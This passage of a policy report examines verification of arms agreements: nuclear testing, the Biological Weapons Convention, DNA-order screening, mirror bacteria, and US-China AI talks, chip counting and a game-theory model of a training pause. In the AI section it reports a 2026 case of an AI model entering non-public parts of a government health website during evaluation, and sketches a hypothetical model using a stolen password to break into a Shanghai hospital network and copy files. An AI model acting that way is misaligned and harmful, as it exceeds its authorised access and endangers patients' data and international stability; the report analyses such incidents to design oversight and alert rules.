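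Monitoring could improve before ratification. In May the United States, France and Britain proposed talks among the five recognised nuclear powers on ways to detect tests of any size. On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground to learn how to recognise small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). American and Chinese officials have also met quietly to discuss the accusation. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) cites a CNN report that Washington had discussed visits to each other's test sites and that Beijing had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. Chinese officials denied making that proposal.

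Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, which would end a halt that began in 1992. Kimball expects other countries would then test too. The United States would probably gain less than its rivals from new tests, since it already has data from more explosions than any other country.

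## Preventing engineered pandemics when inspection is weak

The treaty that bans biological weapons has almost as many members as the United Nations, including all four powers, but it has no inspectors.

### What the 1972 convention bans

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned only the use of biological weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. Members of the convention also promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire them. The ban covers any biological agent or toxin "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification.

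This wording covers even pathogens that nobody has invented yet, but it also means that the same flask of bacteria can be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another, depending on what the owner intends to do with it.

The convention owes much to President Richard Nixon's decision to renounce all biological warfare on 25 November 1969. His order, the US State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, limited American work to defence, though it allowed research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents needed to design defences. Nixon gave up little, because germs were unreliable on a battlefield, the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks, and it had no interest in promoting a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. The administration hoped the announcement would help bring about a treaty.

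Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, and in 1971 the Soviet Union agreed to negotiate on them separately from chemical weapons. It would not accept inspections on its territory. The United States and Britain went ahead without inspections because they had given up biological weapons anyway and thought a country that cheated would gain little.

A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Rhodes and Kemp compare the convention with the later ban on chemical weapons, whose inspection body had about 500 staff and a budget of around €70 million in 2019. The biological convention had a support unit of three people, and now has four.

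### The Soviet programme after signing

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that looked like a civilian drug enterprise. By the late 1980s the whole programme employed perhaps 60,000 people at dozens of sites. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon had ended the American programme. Without inspections, the United States could not prove that the programme had ended.

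The clearest early sign of the programme was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but several respected Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet story plausible. Meselson's team reached the city in 1992 and showed that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

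Defectors revealed much more than outside observation had. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, fled to Britain in 1989 and described the scale of the programme. Alibek left for the United States in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to open their sites to each other. American and British teams visited several civilian institutes, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits ended in the mid-1990s. The US government still says that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

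The Soviet case is strong evidence that a state can hide a huge biological programme for well over a decade, but weaker evidence that inspections would have failed, since nobody tried them while the programme was growing.

### The protocol that collapsed in 2001

In 1995 members of the convention began negotiating a protocol to help check compliance. The final draft would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories and to accept some visits to them. Members could also have requested an investigation of a suspicious site.

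On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he argued that it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would endanger national security and confidential business information. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States would not support the text "even with changes".

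Mahley was probably right that occasional visits to declared sites would not find a secret one. Supporters aimed only to make it harder for a government to hide a programme as large as the Soviet one, by requiring it to declare its main facilities and explain them to visitors. The American government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant able to produce germs, both to study the threat. The United States considered this work defensive, but would have been very suspicious of the same work in Russia.

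The talks might have failed even if the United States had not refused. Russia wanted lists and threshold quantities of banned agents, which Western governments feared would narrow the general ban. China, Iran and others wanted fewer restrictions on trade in biological technology. But the US decision ended the only serious attempt so far to give the convention an inspection system.

### Twenty-one alarms for one violator

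Biological sites are hard to inspect, and the trade-off between openness and security is especially severe for them. A useful weapons laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building, and because microbes multiply, a state can keep a small sample instead of a stockpile. Vaccine makers use much of the same equipment as weapons makers. Inspectors who take samples or read production records may also learn valuable trade secrets. American drug companies became more wary after Russian teams visited Pfizer plants in 1994 as part of an exchange with Moscow.

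To succeed, inspections may have to be so intrusive that few governments would accept them unless they had lost a war. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had the right to go almost anywhere in the country. Iraq still did not admit to making biological weapons until July 1995, after the inspectors had traced its imports of nutrients for growing bacteria and found far more than its hospitals could have used.

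Even a very good test produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose one of 1,000 laboratories is making weapons, and an inspection flags 95% of violators but also 2% of innocent laboratories. Inspecting all 1,000 would very probably flag the violator, along with about 20 innocent laboratories on average, so a flagged laboratory has only about a 4.5% chance of being the violator.

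Repeating the test on the flagged laboratories would help greatly if its mistakes were independent each time.

| Tests failed | Violators flagged, on average | Innocent laboratories flagged, on average | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.95 | 19.98 | 4.5% |
| Two | 0.90 | 0.40 | 69% |
| Three | 0.86 | 0.01 | 99% |

Mistakes would rarely be independent, though. If a vaccine laboratory wrongly fails the first inspection because it handles a dangerous pathogen behind high walls, it will probably fail the second for the same reason. Follow-up therefore needs a different kind of evidence, such as purchase records, private interviews with staff, or a comparison of what the laboratory makes with what it sells. It also needs to happen quickly, because a violator can clean a room in days. Each extra test also gives a violator another chance to pass, so its chance of escaping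 rises from 5% with one test to 14% with three.

Good intelligence beforehand helps even more. If a defector's report raises the chance that a particular laboratory is a violator from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, a single alarm there is 84% likely to be right. Inspections work better for checking specific suspicions than for searching a whole country.

### Trump's AI proposal and the working group

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by building an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". This was a striking change from the US position in 2001, but he gave no details of how the system would work.

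AI could search scientific papers, trade data and satellite images for patterns that human analysts miss. If it cut the false-alarm rate in the example from 2% to 0.2%, there would be about three alarms instead of 21, but about two of the three would still be false. Developers would also have very few confirmed violators to train the system on, and governments could withhold the data it needed. Beijing and Moscow would be unlikely to trust an accusation from an American model they could not examine. AI is therefore more promising as a way to choose sites for inspection than as a substitute for inspectors.

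The convention's members have been discussing verification again since 2022, in a working group that also covers transparency, scientific advances and help for countries under attack. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that in August the group made progress on a body to track scientific developments. Members still disagreed sharply about transfers of materials and technology, and had five days of negotiation left before their recommendations go to a review conference in 2027. On 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

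China, like Russia and India, says it wants a legally binding protocol with verification, and it blames the United States for blocking one. China and Russia risk little by taking this position while American opposition makes a protocol unlikely. If the United States dropped its opposition, that would test whether they would open their own military laboratories to inspectors.

### Attackers who are not governments

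A ban on state biological weapons addresses only part of the danger. An individual could release a pathogen deliberately, a lawful laboratory could let one escape, and governments could turn either outbreak into a global catastrophe by responding too slowly. Stopping attackers requires shared intelligence and control over materials. Preventing accidents requires common safety rules and honest reporting, and a fast response requires early data and an agreed way to distribute vaccines.

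In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. International inspectors would have found nothing illegal at the laboratory. Preventing such an attack depends mainly on how a country supervises its own scientists. Since 2004, a binding Security Council resolution has required every state to keep biological weapons from terrorists, and the United States, Russia and China all voted for it. None of them gains when a terrorist obtains a pathogen, which makes this kind of cooperation easier than arms control.

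Screening of DNA orders applies the same idea to trade. Scientists routinely order synthetic DNA from companies, and a careful company takes several steps before it fills an order:

1. Software compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins.
2. If it finds a match, a specialist examines the order.
3. The company checks who the customer is and whether there is a legitimate reason for the work.
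4. It refuses suspicious orders and may report them to the authorities.

False alarms are less of a problem here than in laboratory inspections, because a company can ask the customer to explain and no government has to accuse another.

Leading suppliers, including American and Chinese companies, have voluntarily screened DNA orders since 2009 through an industry consortium. But suppliers can save money by skipping the checks, and few governments require them by law. American rules issued in 2024 covered only buyers with federal research money, and in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise them. The screening software also needs constant updating. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that existing tools missed many harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. After an update, the tools caught about 97% of those most likely to work.

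The United States and China could close much of this gap by requiring their own suppliers to screen every order. Each could test the other's companies by placing harmless trial orders, and neither would need to inspect the other's military sites. They would eventually have to bring in suppliers in other countries, perhaps by refusing to trade with companies that do not screen.

### Accidents and the origins of COVID-19

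A laboratory accident may already have caused one pandemic, the fairly mild influenza of 1977. The virus was almost identical to strains from the early 1950s, so many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

Nobody has established whether COVID-19 also began with an accident. An international team that went to Wuhan with the World Health Organization (WHO) in early 2021 called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely", but China had given it only summaries of the data on 174 early patients. That July, China rejected a WHO plan that included audits of Wuhan laboratories. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. In June 2025 a WHO expert group said most of the available evidence supported an animal origin. The group said it could not rule out a leak because China had not shared early genetic sequences, details of animals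 sold at markets, or information about laboratory safety.

China's refusal has made it much harder to learn what went wrong, but it does not show that there was a leak. A government might resist an audit to protect secrets, or because it expects its rivals to use any safety failing against it. If investigators had an automatic right to visit after any major outbreak, a request would not amount to an accusation. States would have to agree to this before the next outbreak, while none of them knows which will be under suspicion.

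The WHO Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, creates no right to visit a laboratory. Under the text published by WHO (2025), each country must include laboratory safety in its national plans, subject to its laws and available resources. Members can later adopt guidelines on prevention, but these will not be binding.

### Data early, vaccines later

Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, which allowed vaccine makers to start work immediately. But several Chinese laboratories had decoded the genome more than a week earlier, and the authorities had restricted publication. Zhang Yongzhen's team released it first, without official permission, and officials closed his laboratory the next day. If infections double every four days, an eight-day delay means four times as many people are infected by the time others can respond.

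Countries that share virus samples early complain that they may not get the resulting vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO after learning that a foreign company had used one to develop a vaccine Indonesians might not be able to afford. During COVID-19, rich countries bought most of the first vaccines. The WHO now has an arrangement for influenza that links virus samples to a share of vaccines, and the Pandemic Agreement would extend this arrangement to other diseases.

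In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their production available to the WHO as they produced it. They would donate at least half of this share and offer the rest at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute these supplies according to need.

Countries cannot yet sign the agreement because they have not finished the annex that sets out how sharing would work. In May 2026 they extended the talks by a year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing plans. African countries want the countries that supply pathogens to keep control of the samples and raw data, and they want users to accept binding obligations from the start. The European Union wants to build on existing databases and offer several kinds of access, because it fears that early obligations would slow research and drive companies away.

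Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, proposes keeping the data open and enforcing the obligations when a company seeks to sell its product. Governments have more power over the company at that point, and nobody has to prove which sequence it used. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, an advocacy group, objects that a company that has already used the data could refuse to sign, according to NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). Her objection is weak if large markets require companies to sign a contract before selling there, but strong if the United States stays out, since a company could earn enough there to ignore the other markets.

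The United States has left both the WHO and the negotiations. Its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said of the agreement, "We're not going to participate in that" (People and Power's *WHO Adopts Pandemic Preparedness Pact Amid U.S. Absence and Mixed Reactions* (2025)). NPR reports that Washington is instead making deals with individual countries, giving them health aid in exchange for pathogen data. These deals may give American scientists early warning, but they also give poorer countries a reason to hold back from the common system.

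| | Checking the weapons ban | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Rejected the 2001 protocol, proposed an AI system in 2025 | Refuses to join |
| Russia | Says it wants a binding protocol, but kept visitors out of military laboratories | Abstained in the 2025 vote, citing sovereignty |
| China | Says it wants a binding protocol and fewer export restrictions, but refused audits in Wuhan | Supports it, and wants firmer guarantees of benefits |
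| India | Wants a binding protocol that treats all members equally | Supports it, and wants firmer guarantees of benefits |

China and India belong to the Group for Equity, a bloc of 33 countries in the annex talks. Russia's objection about sovereignty is hard to justify from the Pandemic Agreement's text, which gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns, vaccinations or changes to national law (IISD, *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*, 2025).

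Negotiators met again in November 2026 and repeated their aim of finishing the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex by May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)). The agreement will then need 60 ratifications. The WHO's tobacco treaty needed only 40 and took 21 months from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029, nine years after COVID-19 began.

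### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known organisms build their proteins and DNA from the same forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the predators of ordinary bacteria might be unable to digest it. The scientists feared that it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

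Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try to make one, and that funders not pay for the work, unless strong evidence shows that it would be safe. Some of them had worked towards making one, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had given up her project. The danger is still a prediction based on what biologists know about immunity, and critics such as Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas have called restrictions premature for something so distant.

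The Biological Weapons Convention would not forbid a mirror bacterium made for peaceful research, because it bans agents according to their purpose. A separate agreement should be easier to reach than most that governments have attempted. No army or industry depends on mirror bacteria, and a state that made one would endanger itself as much as its rivals. Researchers could still make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs and cannot reproduce. Laboratories in the United States and China do much of the leading work on these molecules. The two governments could therefore block the most likely routes to a mirror bacterium by refusing to fund them, as long as making one remains too difficult for a small private laboratory.

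## Building agreements on advanced AI

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. By the American account, they also agreed that humans should be involved in every major military action. They have not agreed to limit the training of any model. A limit on training would require each government to disclose much more about its technology than a warning does.

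### Five steps of rising difficulty

| Step | What each side must disclose | How the other could check | US–China record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | What it counts as an advanced model and as an incident | Apply the definitions to past cases and compare answers | Two names for one dialogue |
| Incident channel | What went wrong, when, and whom it may affect | Compare alerts with intrusions seen at home, and hold drills | Agreed in September 2026, without public rules |
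| Exchange of testing methods | How it looks for dangerous abilities, and some results | Run the same test on the same model | On the American agenda |
| Bans on particular uses | Which military decisions use AI, and who approves them | Very hard from outside | Nuclear launch (2024), major military action (2026, by the American account) |
| Limits on training | How many chips it has, where they are and what they are doing | Chip counts, power use, inspections, audits of training records | None |

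The order reflects how hard each step is to carry out and check, though announcing a step can be much easier. The United States and China promised to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions almost two years before they agreed to warn each other about a malfunctioning model, because the promise required no staff, procedures or inspections.

An agreement on advanced AI needs shared definitions, but the two governments don't yet use the same name for the technology. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). Researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI that nobody has built yet, so a treaty clause on "super intelligence" could be read as covering every chatbot or no existing system. Negotiators could avoid this problem by defining the systems covered in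 measurable terms, such as the computing power used in training or the score on an agreed test.

### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, but the declaration does not specify how capable a model must be to count as too dangerous.

The United States and China held their first official talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and never held a second round. Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima commitment did not involve the dispute over chip controls that had troubled the Geneva talks.

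Trump and Xi revived the AI talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the summit and finds a "mutually useful ambiguity", with Washington promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine. In Fudan University's more hopeful view, the meeting moved AI into a more practical kind of dialogue.

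The incident channel took shape in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on it when he met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. Those meetings were part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

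The two governments then published very similar accounts of the result, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), says they agreed to establish an "AI Dialogue" that would meet next "in November". Both accounts include a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House also said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The accounts otherwise match, which is good evidence that Beijing accepted the same commitments Washington announced.

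The evidence for November's Shenzhen understanding is weaker. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and that competition between the two countries would not affect this. In Xinhua's account of the meeting, Xi appealed more generally for both countries to prevent risks from AI and keep it under human control. A general appeal would let China say later that it had promised nothing about particular weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

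The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be an early opportunity to publish rules for the channel.

### An alert about a hospital in Shanghai

Nobody outside the two governments knows what would trigger an alert, who would send it or what the other side would then have to do. Berkowitz raised the first of these questions in September, and all three were still unanswered in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

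An alert might concern an incident like the one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, so nobody was likely to mistake the intrusion for an act of war.

Suppose a model under test at an American company does something similar to a hospital network in Shanghai. (The times are invented.)

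- Hour 0: The model uses a stolen password to enter the network and starts copying files.
- Hour 3: The hospital's security staff see an intrusion from American computers and tell the Chinese authorities.
- Hour 9: The company notices the activity in its logs and shuts the model down.
- Hour 20: The company's lawyers agree to inform the US government.
- Hour 26: American officials send an alert to Beijing.

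For 23 hours, China has good reason to think that American hackers are attacking a hospital. The company first notices the intrusion at hour 9. If the rules gave it two hours to report and the government one hour to pass the report on, the alert would reach China at hour 12, cutting the dangerous period to nine hours. Even an instant alert at hour 9 would leave six hours. China therefore also needs the right to ask the United States about a suspected attack. If Beijing sent a question at hour 3, American officials could call the leading AI companies and might find the cause before the company noticed the intrusion.

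The rules for the channel would have to settle at least five points.

1. **The threshold.** If companies must report every odd result in a test, officials will soon ignore the alerts. If they report only disasters, the alerts will come too late. A workable rule might cover any case in which a model acts without permission on computers in the other country, or probably soon will.
2. **The people.** Someone with technical knowledge and an interpreter has to be on duty at all hours on each side. Bessent's Treasury negotiated the channel, but finance officials cannot order military hackers to hold back, so the duty officer needs a direct line to those who can.
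3. **The message.** It should give the time, the systems affected, what the model did and whether it is still active. A first report will be incomplete, so the sender should promise updates at fixed times.
4. **Duties after an alert.** The sender could promise to stop the model and preserve its logs. The receiver could promise to confirm receipt and to ask questions before it retaliates. Neither is likely to promise never to retaliate.
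5. **Proof.** A government could blame a runaway model for an attack it had ordered. The receiver will want logs that its own experts can examine, while the company will want to protect its model and its customers.

Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side could misread a technical failure as an attack without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond. EconoTimes reports both his view and the gaps in the official statements.

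Governments have written rules like these before. After the Chernobyl nuclear reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for more than two days, until a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. By September of that year, states had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, to which all four powers now belong. It requires notice when a release of radioactive material could matter for safety in another country. It also lists what the notice must contain and requires contact points that are always available. States negotiated the convention in only months, but they did so after a disaster, and radiation is much easier to measure than the intentions behind a cyberattack.

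An incident channel is hard to check because silence could mean that nothing has happened or that the other side is hiding something. Regular drills would at least show that someone answers. China and the United States could also compare the alerts they receive with intrusions their own defenders find. Their armed forces are due to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication, and the people running the military channel and the incident channel would need a way to reach each other.

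### Sharing tests without sharing weapons

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's published summary of the September agreement didn't mention testing. The exchange would not oblige either government to delay a model, which probably makes it easier for Trump to accept, since he said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead.

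A test for hacking ability consists of practice targets, instructions for the model and a way of scoring the results. The two countries could share all three if the targets are harmless. They would have to be more careful with biology, because a good set of questions about making a pathogen is a guide to what an attacker needs to know. A developer that knows the exact questions can also train a model to pass without making it safer. Testers could share their methods and keep some of the questions secret.

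American and Chinese testers could check each other's competence by testing the same openly published model. If the Americans found that it completed 40% of a set of hacking tasks and the Chinese found only 12%, the Chinese team would probably be failing to draw out the model's full ability. The teams could then compare methods without entering each other's laboratories.

Access to the models themselves would be harder to agree on. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so American testers can study them without permission, while the leading American companies keep their weights secret. A reciprocal right to test unreleased models would therefore give China more new access than the United States, though Washington would learn about Chinese models before their release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with non-sensitive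 technical information, but warns that distrust could limit even that exchange.

### A human who has twenty seconds

Bans on particular uses limit how a state employs AI but not what it builds. A rule requiring human involvement is fairly clear for nuclear launch, since very few people can order one and the order is a distinct event. The rule is much vaguer for other military action. Suppose an AI system proposes 180 targets an hour, which gives an officer 20 seconds to approve each. The officer is involved in every decision but has little chance of noticing a mistake. Neither government has said how much time or information the human must have, or when an operation becomes "major".

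Outsiders can hardly check such a promise. The relevant software is inside secret command systems, and a government could change it soon after inspectors left. States could publish their approval procedures or demonstrate them in an exercise, which would reveal what they intend but not what they would do in a war. The commitments on nuclear launch and major operations are easy to keep in peacetime, but a state under heavy attack, with communications failing, might hand more decisions to machines.

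The United Nations has taken up the smaller military actions that the Shenzhen understanding leaves out. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text, and that the meeting did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The forum works by consensus, so any of the four powers can block a text. Compliance with even a binding text would be hard to verify, because a drone that a person steers can look identical to one that chooses its own targets.

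The UN's work on civilian AI focuses less on restraint. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI each year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither has a mandate to deal with military AI. When the assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, including the United States, voted against.

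China's foreign ministry repeated in September that it wants the UN to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But the UN's panel cannot inspect a laboratory or stop a model. It might contribute most to a US-China deal by supplying definitions and danger levels that neither country wrote, if Washington is willing to use work from a body it voted against.

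### Counting chips and checking what they do

Of the five steps, only a limit on training would directly slow the development of more dangerous models. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considered how rivals might check compliance with such a limit. They concluded that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology, though states would need to invest in verification and want it to work.

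Chips are the natural starting point for an agreement, because frontier training runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for months and only a few factories can make the best ones. Each side could declare how many it has and where they are. Inspectors could compare these declarations with factory and sales records and check serial numbers at sites chosen at random. The initial count would be the weakest part, because smugglers have moved chips into China and Chinese companies now make many of their own. If a country had three million chips and the count was uncertain by 2%, it could hide 60,000.

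Power use gives a rough independent check on how many chips a site has. With cooling, 100,000 modern chips need about 150 megawatts, roughly as much as a small city. Satellite images can show the substations and cooling equipment for a site of that size, and electricity companies keep records of the power it uses. A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 15 megawatts, so it could pass for an ordinary factory.

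Neither chip counts nor power data show whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers. For that, inspectors need records from inside. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Chips regularly store a short fingerprint of the model weights they are working on.
2. The developer keeps the full weights from many points in the training run, together with the data and instructions used.
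3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and ask the developer to show which training run produced each fingerprint.
4. They repeat a small part of that run on a computer both sides trust and see whether they get the same weights.

Random checks are effective at declared sites. If 1% of a data centre's chips are working on a secret run, checking 300 chips at random has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A trusted computer could stay inside the building and report only whether the records match, like the information barriers that scientists have designed for warhead inspections. Each side would still worry that the other had tampered with the chips or the computer.

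An undeclared site is a bigger problem. Suppose a treaty bans any training run of more than 10²⁷ operations and each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A run of that size would take 116 days on 100,000 chips but more than three years on 10,000 hidden ones, which would give spies and whistleblowers a reasonable chance to find it. But researchers keep finding more efficient training methods. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, a run that started two years later could reach the same ability on the hidden chips in about four months. The limit would therefore have to fall over time, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites.

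### Why the time to respond shrinks

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would rely on this kind of verification for years. The two countries would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited clusters.

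*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines whether such a pause could last. In its model, one country is six months behind the leader and at first gets 81% of its progress by learning from what the leader has already done. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. If both countries pause and the follower secretly starts again, the leader has those 12 months to notice and restart.

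This time shrinks because, in the model, data centres keep growing during the pause and computing power doubles every six months. Both countries' AI stays at the same level, but a follower that cheats later has more computing power to use. After two years, it would need less than six months to catch up.

Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring. In the main example, each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time and 1.0 if it does. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection in time reaches 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Each country gets 1.5 more from the agreement than from a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring.

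| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

In Gan's model, the cost of deterring cheating passes 1.5 at month 18.9. After that, the two governments could still deter cheating, but each would rather race. The date shifts a lot under different assumptions.

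| Change to the main example | Last month at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| A country needs a month to restart after it detects cheating | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never holds |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It never holds |

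Plan A's pause would last 60 months, so it fails the test on these figures. That is a reason to redesign the plan, but it does not prove that the plan cannot work. Gan stresses that the payoffs and the cost of monitoring are illustrative, and the example freezes AI at an earlier stage than Plan A would. A treaty could also change how fast computing power grows. If the two countries stopped adding chips during the pause, the time to respond in Gan's model would stop shrinking. Their AI companies would object strongly, however, because they also need chips to serve customers.

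Some of the simplifications make the agreement look easier than it would be. The inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm, but in reality a false alarm might restart the race by mistake. A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that success rate to 10% at the start of the pause, the two sides would need six times as much monitoring, which would cost about three and a half times as much as either would pay.

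Gan also makes the agreement look more fragile by assuming that the leader has lost once the follower passes the level at which the leader paused. In the same model, a leader that waited out a full three-year pause while the follower cheated would still be the first to build AI better than top experts at everything. If all that matters is who builds such AI first, the follower gains much less by cheating during the pause.

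Gan also runs the model with the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At first, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather let it continue than race against it. The follower would know this, so the leader's threat to restart would not deter it. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes less deadly and the threat becomes believable, but by month 10.4 the monitoring costs too much. Extreme danger can therefore make an agreement harder to enforce, even though it gives both countries more reason to want one.

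### A narrow exchange or a treaty

Supporters of a narrow technical exchange can point out that governments could start it now, because it needs no US Senate vote and reveals few secrets. It could also survive a quarrel over Taiwan better than a long negotiation could, and it would produce things a treaty needs, such as agreed tests and officials who know whom to call. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough in the September summit but thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

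The case for a treaty is that none of these measures stops either country from building dangerous AI. An incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the accident is a permanent loss of control. Better tests can reveal that a model is dangerous, but a government that fears falling behind may allow its release anyway. A verified limit on training would reduce that fear, because each side would know that the other had also stopped at the limit.

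At present, a treaty seems more likely to reduce the largest risk, but the two governments seem more likely to accept a narrow exchange. The gap between the two proposals depends partly on verification, which the countries could begin to test without agreeing to any limit. For example, each could let the other count the chips in one civilian data centre and try out an audit on an old model with no commercial value. These trials would cost little and show whether the methods work on real equipment.

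The nuclear precedent suggests that small steps can lead to large ones, but slowly. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, first limited long-range missiles in 1972 and began inspecting each other's missile bases in 1988. Under Plan A, Washington and Beijing would go from an incident channel with no published rules to an agreement not to race in about three years.
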